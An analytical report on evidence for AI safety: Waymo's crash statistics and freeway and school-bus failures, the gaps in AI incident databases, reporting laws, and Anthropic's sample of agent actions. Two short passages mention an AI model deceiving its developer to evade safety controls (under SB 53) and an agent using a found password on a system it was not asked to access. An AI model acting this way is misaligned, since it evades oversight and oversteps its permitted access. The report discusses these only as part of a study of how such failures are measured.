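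On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanent steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit of their safety certification the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Because passengers can't take over the driving, these cars should eventually produce a record with far fewer human corrections. However, remote staff may still intervene, and the first miles come from one city.

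Until then, neither company's evidence covers foggy nights on country roads. Drive Pilot won't switch on in those conditions. Tesla warns in its manual that low visibility "can significantly degrade performance" but leaves the decision to use Full Self-Driving to the driver, who will often take over before anything happens.

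## Waymo's move from city streets to freeways

Waymo's taxis have no driver to brake or steer, so their crash record doesn't have the main weakness of Tesla's, though remote staff can advise the taxis in ambiguous situations. Waymo built that record on city streets, and in 2025 it began taking passengers onto freeways. The move is close to a natural experiment in whether a strong record carries over to a new domain, because the roads changed while the operator and its driving system stayed largely the same.

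### The record on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports on its safety page that they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. The human figure is for surface streets and excludes freeways.

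| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Human serious-injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's serious-injury crashes (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.39 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0 |
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.21 | 3 |

Three crashes is a small sample, but chance can't explain a gap this wide. The exact Poisson method that Waymo uses for its crash rates shows that a fleet with 3 serious crashes could have a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over the same miles. If the human figure is right, the true reduction is between 85% and 99%. Results for single cities are less certain. A fleet only as safe as Atlanta's human drivers would have had no serious crash in 8.6 million miles about 15% of the time.

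The count of 3 could also rise, because Waymo uses police reports to decide which crashes were serious and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%.

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Its total is just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed even if the cars never killed anyone. Waymo instead cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the original crashes were all between human drivers, so the simulation tests whether the software avoids human mistakes and can't reveal mistakes that only the software would make.

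### How Waymo matches the crashes

Waymo has to report almost any contact that causes damage or injury to federal regulators, while police records include only the human crashes that someone reported. Comparing the two totals directly would make Waymo look much worse than it is. The company therefore focuses on injuries and airbag deployments, which both sources record fairly well. It counts a Waymo crash as serious if the police recorded anyone involved as incapacitated or killed, regardless of who was at fault or whether that person was in the Waymo. It applies the same test to human crashes.

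The units being compared also have to match. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company that counts how often its own cars crash should compare that rate with the second figure. If it used the first, a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would look over 70% more dangerous.

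For injuries of any severity, Waymo raises the human rate because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to serious injuries, so it doesn't affect the 95% figure.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers still can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the comparison understates Waymo's advantage if its cars do more than their share of night driving and overstates it if they do less. The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, though old cars probably explain little of the gap. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and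 found that Waymo's injury claims were 92% below those for all human-driven vehicles and 90% below those for recent models.

### Why the benchmark needs reweighting

The human rate of 0.21 for all areas is an average of the city rates, weighted by how far Waymo's cars drove in each city. If a fleet drove only in Phoenix and had serious crashes as often as human drivers there, at 0.10 per million miles, it would look about 52% safer when compared with the average. A fleet that drove only in San Francisco and matched human drivers there, at 0.39, would look 86% more dangerous.

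Waymo makes the same adjustment within each city, by weighting the human crash rate in each small area by its own miles there. Suppose human drivers in some city have 0.6 serious crashes per million miles in the centre and 0.1 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre. The city average is 0.2. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre should face a benchmark of

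0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45

If that fleet has 0.3 serious crashes per million miles, its rate is 50% higher than the city average but a third lower than the rate for people driving in the same places. Adjusting for location probably helps Waymo, because robotaxis follow customers into dense areas, where crash rates are generally higher, but the adjusted comparison is still the right one.

Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, so it can't yet extend this adjustment to freeways.

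### What the city record suggested about freeways

There was good reason to expect the record to hold in new places. Waymo states on the same page that its process should give "similar safety impact results as Waymo expands into new areas". Its cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in all five cities, from 65% fewer in Los Angeles to 90% fewer in San Francisco. That is fair evidence about surface streets in a sixth city with similar weather (none of the five gets much snow).

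Moving to freeways is a bigger change, because about 63% of the injury crashes that Waymo avoided were of kinds that rarely happen there. Its cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They were in 7 with pedestrians instead of 93, and in 9 with cyclists instead of 65. Without these crashes, the overall reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to about 67%. For rear-end crashes, which do happen on freeways, the reduction is 48%.

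So anyone studying the city record could have predicted a smaller advantage on freeways, but not that the cars would drive into closed lanes.

Another recall suggested that Waymo's cars can fail in different ways on faster roads. In May 2026, Waymo told regulators that on higher-speed roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

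### Closed lanes

Public data make it hard to tell how much freeway practice the cars had before passengers rode in them, because California's disengagement reports didn't separate freeway miles from the rest. Waymo's public service expanded in 2025 onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). By November 2026 it also used freeways in Miami and Austin, bringing the total to five of Waymo's 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

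NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) includes Waymo's chronology of the first failures. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone. Five more such events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane into lanes with active construction. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too much weight on avoiding some other hazard, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

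The company's safety board decided on 8 June to issue a recall. New software started going out on 16 June, and freeway driving began to resume on 25 June. Waymo had designed the update to recognise construction zones better, to give them more priority over other hazards, and to slow the car if it might already be in one. The update also let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a closure.

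Those 13 events happened on only three days. The cars share software, so an arrangement of cones that causes one car to make a mistake may cause the same mistake in every other Waymo that passes that night. Human drivers' mistakes are more independent. The rule of three assumes independent trials, so it would overstate how much a thousand successful trips past the same well-marked closure show about a robotaxi fleet's reliability.

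Despite the June fix, eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, according to later recall documents cited by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Those presumably include the best-known one, on 5 November, when three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The following day, a Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Three more closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November.

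### The ban and the second recall

On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order covered Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A DMV spokesperson told KQED that incidents had occurred after earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). When the ban became public on 17 November, Waymo said it had also stopped freeway trips in its other markets.

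Two days later, Waymo filed two recalls. One is for closed freeway lanes, and *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reported that it still had no final fix at the end of November. The other is for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo had finished updating the cars for that problem on 6 November, before filing the recall.

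The DMV used its permit powers to take the cars off California's freeways without a lawsuit. The ban also stops Waymo from adding to its record of driverless freeway driving. To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to show that its system reliably detects and responds to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Potter notes that the company is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. They will presumably take over before a car enters a closed lane.

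### School buses

The 95% figure doesn't cover freeways, so the failures there don't affect it. Another set of failures occurred on surface streets, which the figure does cover, but these don't affect it either.

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In the case that led to a federal investigation in October 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove around it. According to NHTSA, the car passed near students getting off on one side of the bus, then passed the extended stop arm on the other. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars sometimes stopped for a bus, or began to, and then set off again too early.

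Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025 and said it believed the cars were now better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made changes to solve the problem. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) gives totals of 19 violations recorded by the Austin schools and six by those in Atlanta. Waymo filed a recall in December. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating further Austin cases from 12 and 14 January 2026, and says the second involved a bus on a special-needs route.

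On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

That finding means little without knowing how many miles Waymo drove before and after the fix. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was driving about 2 million a week that autumn, so it had driven roughly 136 million by the time of the fix. It drove about the same distance again between the fix and the following June. If the fix had changed nothing, about half of all violations up to June would have come after it. A fix that prevented nine in ten violations should have left far fewer after it than before.

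The comparison would be misleading if people became much more likely to report violations once the investigation started, which is plausible. Outsiders can't check because the total number of incidents is not public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but most American schools close for the summer, and a car is cited only if someone catches it.

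Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus cases, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*. Waymo's headline comparisons count only crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, so they leave out illegal passes that hit nobody. This is outcome selection, in which the choice of outcome decides which failures count. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, so that crash belongs in the injury count. Driving past children as they leave a bus may be worse driving, even though it happened to injure no one.

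The violations are near misses, and there are too few to show how dangerous they are. Even if none of the 25 passes recorded by the two school districts caused a collision, the chance of one could still be as high as 11% per pass.

### Reconciling the vehicle counts

News reports about these recalls give several different numbers of cars. Most of the differences come from which cars each filing covers:

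| Filing | Cars | Which cars |
|---|---|---|
| School-bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars that needed the school-bus update |
| Freeway recall, June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway use |
| School-bus query, November 2026 | 2,895 | Cars in NHTSA's review of the earlier fix |
| Both recalls of November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth- and sixth-generation cars, apparently the whole fleet |

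One report put the number of cars in the November recalls at 3,871, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. That report probably repeated the June figure. St-Pierre describes the school-bus query as covering nearly three quarters of Waymo's fleet, which is right for a fleet of 3,871 cars, but the share would be 65% for a fleet of 4,488. The query covers fewer cars than the recall under review, perhaps because some cars have since left service.

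Waymo put the share of cars with the defect at 100% in June because they all ran the same software, so 13 events among 3,871 cars does not mean that one car in 300 was faulty. A car can enter a closed lane only if it comes across one, so calculating a failure rate would require the number of closures the cars encountered. The June filing gives neither that number nor the freeway miles.

### What the record supports

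The estimated 95% reduction in serious crashes is sound for surface streets in the five areas, and it means that dozens of people avoided serious injury. The failures on freeways and near school buses are not reasons to lower the estimate.

When it announced the November recalls, Waymo repeated that its technology outperforms comparable human benchmarks. That is true of crashes in cities, but those crash rates don't measure whether a car will drive through a line of cones. Waymo also argues on its safety page that its low crash rates show its cars can handle many of the challenging situations that people handle. This argument is sound for common situations that often end in a crash, such as another driver running a red light, but weak for rare situations and for those where a mistake usually does no harm because nobody happens to be in the way.

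Critics can also draw too strong a conclusion from these events. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane events of October and November, and described none in its chronology of the 13 earlier ones. Human drivers also enter closed lanes and hit road workers, and the June filing has no human rate for comparison. Waymo's cars may crash less often on freeways than human drivers do, even counting construction zones.

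But the lack of collisions is weak evidence of safety. If the 24 entries were independent, the chance of a collision could be as high as 12% each time a car drove into a closed lane. They were not independent, because several cars met similar conditions on the same day, so the upper limit is higher.

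## What AI incident databases leave out

The public knows about Waymo's closed-lane incidents because a company that recalls cars in the United States has to explain the defect to the government. Most AI failures don't have to be reported this way, so researchers, journalists and insurers often rely on public databases of AI incidents. These databases are good sources on the ways AI can cause harm, but they can't show how often it does, and they contain no evidence about uses that nobody has tried.

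### How an event enters a database

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2018. Volunteers submit public documents, mostly news articles, and editors decide whether each one describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as a specific event in which an AI system helped cause an alleged harm or near miss. The harm can be an injury, a financial loss, a damaged reputation or a violation of civil liberties. It needn't be severe, so a court filing that a lawyer had to correct can count, but ordinary inconvenience doesn't.

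Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the AIID's 5,866 submissions by about May 2026. Most of these contributors read about an event in the news and passed the article on.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, collects AI incidents automatically. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could have) and unrelated news. The page gives two averages for how many qualify each day, 10 and 30. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, so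 a later article about a lawsuit or an inquiry is likely to become a separate entry.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label the AI Incident Database's reports by cause, type of harm and other features, and doesn't collect incidents itself. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker had labelled 1,600 incidents. The model also rates the severity of ten kinds of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

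In May 2026 the AIID listed 1,460 incidents, and the OECD listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Duplicates account for part of the gap. In September, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the two databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository. It removed OECD entries that described no actual harm and merged the duplicates, which left 6,129 OECD incidents that the other two databases lacked.

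### What the entries are about

Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have labelled a subset of AIID incidents by sector. They also marked which ones met their stricter definition of AI harm, under which the harm must be directly linked to the AI's behaviour. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* include these counts:

| Sector | All labelled incidents | Incidents meeting CSET's definition |
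|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 |
| Transport and storage | 28 | 21 |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 |
| Health and social work | 15 | 7 |
| Finance and insurance | 7 | 4 |

The low count for health care in this table probably reflects what reporters can see more than how often medical AI fails. The Epic sepsis model missed 1,709 cases of sepsis at a single hospital, and none of those misses would have made the news on its own.

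Figures on severity are harder to interpret. Incidents with moderate or severe harm in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. The tracker also sorts incidents by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, which depend on what a system is for rather than how much harm it did. It puts 26% of incidents in the high-risk level and 5% in the prohibited one, so about two thirds come from uses that the Act treats as less risky. A language model assigns the labels, and some may be wrong. The MIT team reports that the model agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other, but that a systematic validation study is unfinished.

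About half of the incidents were intentional, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative attributes around half to systems that generate video, voices or images. When a fraudster clones someone's voice to steal money, the software has usually done what its user wanted. Such incidents are evidence of misuse and give little information about reliability.

### Failures that never become entries

The AIID has no field for exposure. An entry about a chatbot's bad advice doesn't include how many people asked it for advice that day, and often nobody outside the company knows the number.

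Near misses can qualify, but only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. This counts, but it usually wouldn't if the robot had detected the problem and shut itself down. They also presume that editors will exclude errors that stay in testing or private drafts.

These rules may exclude failures that staff catch. Suppose a nurse at the imaginary hospital checks every dose the model writes and stops a dangerous one. The guide's definition of an AI system can include human operators and workflows, so an editor could treat the nurse as a built-in safeguard that worked and reject the case. Editors would rarely have to decide such a case, because hospitals seldom publish the errors their nurses catch and the AIID accepts only public evidence.

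Companies could fill some of these gaps, but they have a legal reason not to. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that a plaintiff's lawyer would want to obtain any detailed internal account of an AI's harm. McGregor had run the database for eight years and hoped that companies and governments would be sharing incidents widely by now, but they aren't. Confidential settlements hide more incidents, because if a company pays an injured customer before anyone files a lawsuit, there may be no document for a volunteer to submit.

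McGregor's explanation is plausible, but it is one informed person's view rather than a measurement. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings that US-listed companies make to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them (1.7%). However, those filings only have to cover risks that matter to investors, so a company might omit an incident because it was too small to affect the share price. If McGregor is right, liability distorts the evidence by affecting which incidents get reported, even where it doesn't keep AI out of high-stakes work.

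### Equal counts, unequal rates

A hypothetical database lists 50 incidents from AI that writes marketing copy and 50 from AI that calculates drug doses. It lists none from AI that performs surgery, because no hospital uses such AI.

| | Marketing copy | Drug doses | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Uses | 1 billion | 10 million | 0 |
| Recorded incidents per million uses | 0.05 | 5 | Unknown |

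If the database includes every failure, the dosing AI's failure rate is 100 times the marketing AI's, although their incident counts are equal. Surgery has the lowest incident count, but its failure rate could be anything.

Now suppose that reporters hear about one dosing failure in five but only one marketing failure in 500. The true totals are then 250 dosing failures and 25,000 marketing failures, and both systems fail 25 times per million uses. The hundredfold difference came entirely from reporting. A reader who has only the counts can't tell which situation is real, and would need to know both the number of uses and the share of failures that gets reported.

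### Dramatic failures and absent ones

News reports are a biased sample of events. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites research on fatal air accidents between 1996 and 2017, which found that news attention per accident rose even as accidents became rarer. AI coverage has similar biases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that its sources favour sudden, alarming events. Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event to report.

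Mengesha and colleagues list six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and report it. The report must then reach the database, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. Differences at each step compound. If a dramatic event has a 90% chance of passing each step and a quiet event has a 50% chance, their chances of becoming entries are 53% and 1.6%, so the dramatic event is 34 times as likely to appear.

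Media selection of this kind can make AI look more dangerous than it is, while deployment selection makes it look safer, because nobody sees how it would fail in places where it isn't used. The two biases don't cancel out, because they affect different failures. If the hospital's managers searched the AIID before letting their model write doses, they would find hundreds of deepfakes and frauds, which might frighten them but would give them almost no evidence about whether the model gets doses right.

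A real case shows how far counts can stray from rates. Mengesha and colleagues studied conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated how many such conversations took place, and in how many the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
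| All conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by two thirds and their share of all conversations nearly halved. These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. The researchers' uncertainty analysis gave only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation fell. Even so, 12 entries are a tiny fraction of any plausible number of harmful conversations.

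### The editors' hard cases

Counting incidents also requires judgement. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and describes four recurring difficulties.

Some harms have no clear start or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and some of the families' children went into foster care. It isn't clear when the algorithm began to influence decisions, or when the harm to a separated family stops. Database editors could also record the scandal as one incident or as one per family.

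Other failures repeat so often that the editors can't write an entry for each. A translation program, for example, can make the same biased error for thousands of people. The editors call a separate event a "variant" if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm. One entry can therefore represent one victim or many. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the 12 matching entries for 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all of them from two entries about broad patterns.

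The third difficulty is harm to society as a whole. The AIID includes a report that YouTube recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election, but it is unclear whether any individual viewer suffered harm.

The last difficulty is missing information. Editors often don't know which model was involved, and sometimes the logs no longer exist. They also have to judge whether the harm would have happened without the AI, which nobody can observe directly. Paeth and colleagues point out that mandatory reporting would not fully solve this.

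Concerns without a specific harmful event are even harder to fit into an incident database. According to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022), two years after the AIID's launch its review queue had a backlog of what the editors call "issues", reports that didn't meet the criteria for incidents but showed where AI could cause harm. For a domain where nobody has deployed AI, such a report may be the only evidence.

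### A proposal to bound what is missing

Srivastava and Sah suggest applying Manski's worst-case bounds to incident databases when testing whether more automated systems cause more harm. The bounds would show how far the answer could change if some fraction of incidents went unreported.

Suppose a database has 75 incidents from highly automated systems and 25 from closely supervised ones, with equal use of both. The automated systems appear to be three times as harmful. If half of all incidents went unreported, another 100 are missing. If all of those came from supervised systems, the true counts would be 75 and 125, and the automated systems would be safer. If all came from automated systems, the counts would be 175 and 25. The automated systems could therefore be anywhere from 0.6 to 7 times as harmful as the supervised ones. If even a third of all incidents went unreported, the two kinds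 of system could be equally harmful.

This is a sound way to show how little the counts establish, but Srivastava and Sah don't compute the bounds. To do so, they would need to know how much people use each kind of system and how many incidents go unreported, which is the hardest number to find. They leave the testing to future work. They also suggest the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden difference between the systems would have to be to explain the result. For a ratio of 3, it is 3 + √(3 × 2), or about 5.4. The E-value helps with confounding but doesn't account for missing reports.

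Srivastava and Sah also complain that most incident taxonomies, including the AIID's, don't record how automated a system was. CSET's labels do include a level of autonomy, but only for incidents its analysts have reviewed.

### What companies must report by law

The oldest of the main legal duties is NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required companies to report certain car crashes since 2021. New filings were still appearing in November 2026. Companies must report a crash within 30 seconds of automated driving if it damaged property, set off an airbag, led to a tow, put someone in hospital, killed someone, or involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

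These reports come much closer to a full count than news articles do, and people can combine them with mileage to calculate a rate. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reports for automated vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but they estimate that driving rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so reports per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. The 2025 mileage is uncertain because the estimate depends on Waymo's share of the industry. The rate fell under both shares they considered, to about 7.5 with the higher share and about 4.4 with the lower.

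California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to the few companies that develop the most advanced models. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as catastrophic harm or a loss of control that injures someone. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in 2027.

The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The requirement for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The Act set August 2026 as the start for high-risk systems, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for those systems.

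| | Federal crash reporting | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | A crash with damage or injury | Catastrophic harm or loss of control | Serious harm |
| Who sees the reports | The public, with some details redacted | The state | National or EU authorities |
| Would it include a high-stakes failure that did no harm? | No | In one narrow case | No |

SB 53 requires developers to report one kind of incident even if nobody has been hurt, which is when a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. The requirement applies if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

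Mandatory reporting rules often leave out AI failures that cause no harm. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 24 times without a reported collision, so those events would not have required crash reports. If an AI system recommended a wrong dose and a nurse caught it, the error would not be a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act, because the definition requires harm.

Companies can report much more than this when rules and culture support it. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the US aviation regulator. They also caution that one system can rarely serve both learning and punishment, because people who expect a fine are less likely to volunteer a report. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define AI incident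 terms and begin work towards federal reporting.

### Databases built to prevent repeats

The AIID's editors can fairly say that they never set out to measure rates. Paeth and colleagues describe the goal as making similar incidents less likely. One well-documented case can be enough for that. A bank that reads about a voice-cloning scam can change how it verifies callers without knowing how common such scams are. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against treating incident counts as safety rates without a sound measure of exposure, and add that incidents may have occurred even where none are recorded.

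The defence is good, but McGregor has also called the AI Incident Database (AIID) "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world". Aviation, the project's model, measures its progress against exposure. Aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AIID's site, but the AIID has no equivalent of passenger miles.

Other people have used the counts as evidence of a trend in harm. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) write that the AIID "shows a rapid growth in AI incidents since 2010". Their chart plots the cumulative total, which would keep rising even if incidents became rarer every year. In a TIME article about AI's potential for harm becoming clearer, Booth (2026) wrote that AIID incident reports, as he accurately called them, grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. But ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 140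 million to 300 million during 2024, by Mengesha and colleagues' figures, so incidents per user may well have fallen.

A type of failure can also become more common while its share of incidents falls. The MIT tracker shows that the share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, but this doesn't establish that AI became more reliable. For example, if such failures rose from 60 to 90 while deepfakes pushed total incidents from 100 to 300, their share would fall from 60% to 30%.

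*Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes a more careful attempt by comparing an index of incidents, partly drawn from the AIID, with how much people use AI. It acknowledges that the index is biased because more public interest in AI produces more reports, while individual failures get less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that underreporting is by far the larger problem. An insurer relying on such an index could therefore cut its prices because incidents per use appeared to fall, when only news coverage had declined.

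## AI agents: a record made mostly in software work

Incident databases list failures without the number of uses. For AI agents, the AI company Anthropic has published a sample of almost a million actions, but without a count of failures. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as by running code, sending messages or changing a database. A chatbot can suggest a dose to a nurse at the imaginary hospital, but an agent with access to the pharmacy's ordering system could order it.

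An agent's tools limit how much harm its mistakes can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) distinguishes tools that only read or analyse data from action tools, which change something outside the model. Action tools rose from 27% of tool downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads are a rough proxy for use, since a developer may install a tool and never run it, but a change this large probably means agents have more chances to do damage than they used to.

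### A sample of 998,481 actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws mainly on data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its public API, through which other companies' software uses its Claude models. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the API. Each tool call is a single action, such as editing a file. Privacy rules kept them from reading the calls, so they had Claude classify each one from its context.

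Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls, and no other field for more than a few percent. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

People were involved less often in harder work. They were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as changing one line of code, and 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

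These figures cover one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and they depend on Claude's judgement. Manual checks found that Claude sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share is probably below 73%. The researchers also couldn't tell real actions from tests, and they suspect that many of the riskiest-looking calls came from security evaluations. When they grouped similar actions to score their risk, they left out actions performed by too few customers, which is where a new high-stakes use would probably start.

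Sampling single calls also inflates software's share of tasks. Suppose a coding task takes 50 calls and any other task takes 10. If half of all calls are for coding, only one in six tasks is a coding task. A single call can also look harmless when the full sequence is not. Reading a file that contains a password is routine, but it is part of a problem if the agent then uses the password on a system it was not asked to access.

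### What a clean record would show

Anthropic did not measure how often the actions went wrong. If someone had checked all 998,481 and found no failures, the overall failure rate would be at most about 1 in 333,000 by the rule of three. But only about 8,000 of the actions were irreversible, so the upper bound on their failure rate would be about 1 in 2,700, which is 125 times weaker.

The bound is weaker still for irreversible actions that nobody supervises. If 27% of the 8,000 irreversible actions had no human involved, the same share as in the whole sample, there would be about 2,200 of them and the bound would be about 1 in 720. Most of those might be emails. If deletions of a company's database made up one call in a million, a sample of this size would have a 37% chance of containing none.

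Because irreversible actions are so rare, small classification errors also matter a great deal. If Claude wrongly labelled just 0.5% of the reversible actions as irreversible, about 5,000 of the 8,000 would be mistakes, and the bound for the remaining 3,000 would be about 1 in 1,000. Claude probably also labelled some irreversible actions as reversible, because a deletion can be reversed only if a backup exists, and the call may not show whether one does.

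### Other evidence on what agents do

Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, covering October 2025 to April 2026. These sessions add a lot of data on agent use in coding, which already accounted for most of the record.

Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, looked beyond any single developer by collecting 177,436 publicly available tools that agents can use. Software tools made up 67% of the collection and about nine tenths of the downloads. Stein also compares this with other companies' usage data, sorted by the occupation that would normally do the work:

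| Source | What it measures | Share in computing and mathematical occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Public agent tools | Downloads, to February 2026 | 92% |
| OpenRouter, a marketplace for models | Text processed, May to November 2025 | 58% |
| Claude API | Usage, November 2025 | 52% |
| Comet, Perplexity's browser agent | Queries, July to October 2025 | 30% |
| World workforce | Workers, 2023 to 2024 | 1.8% |

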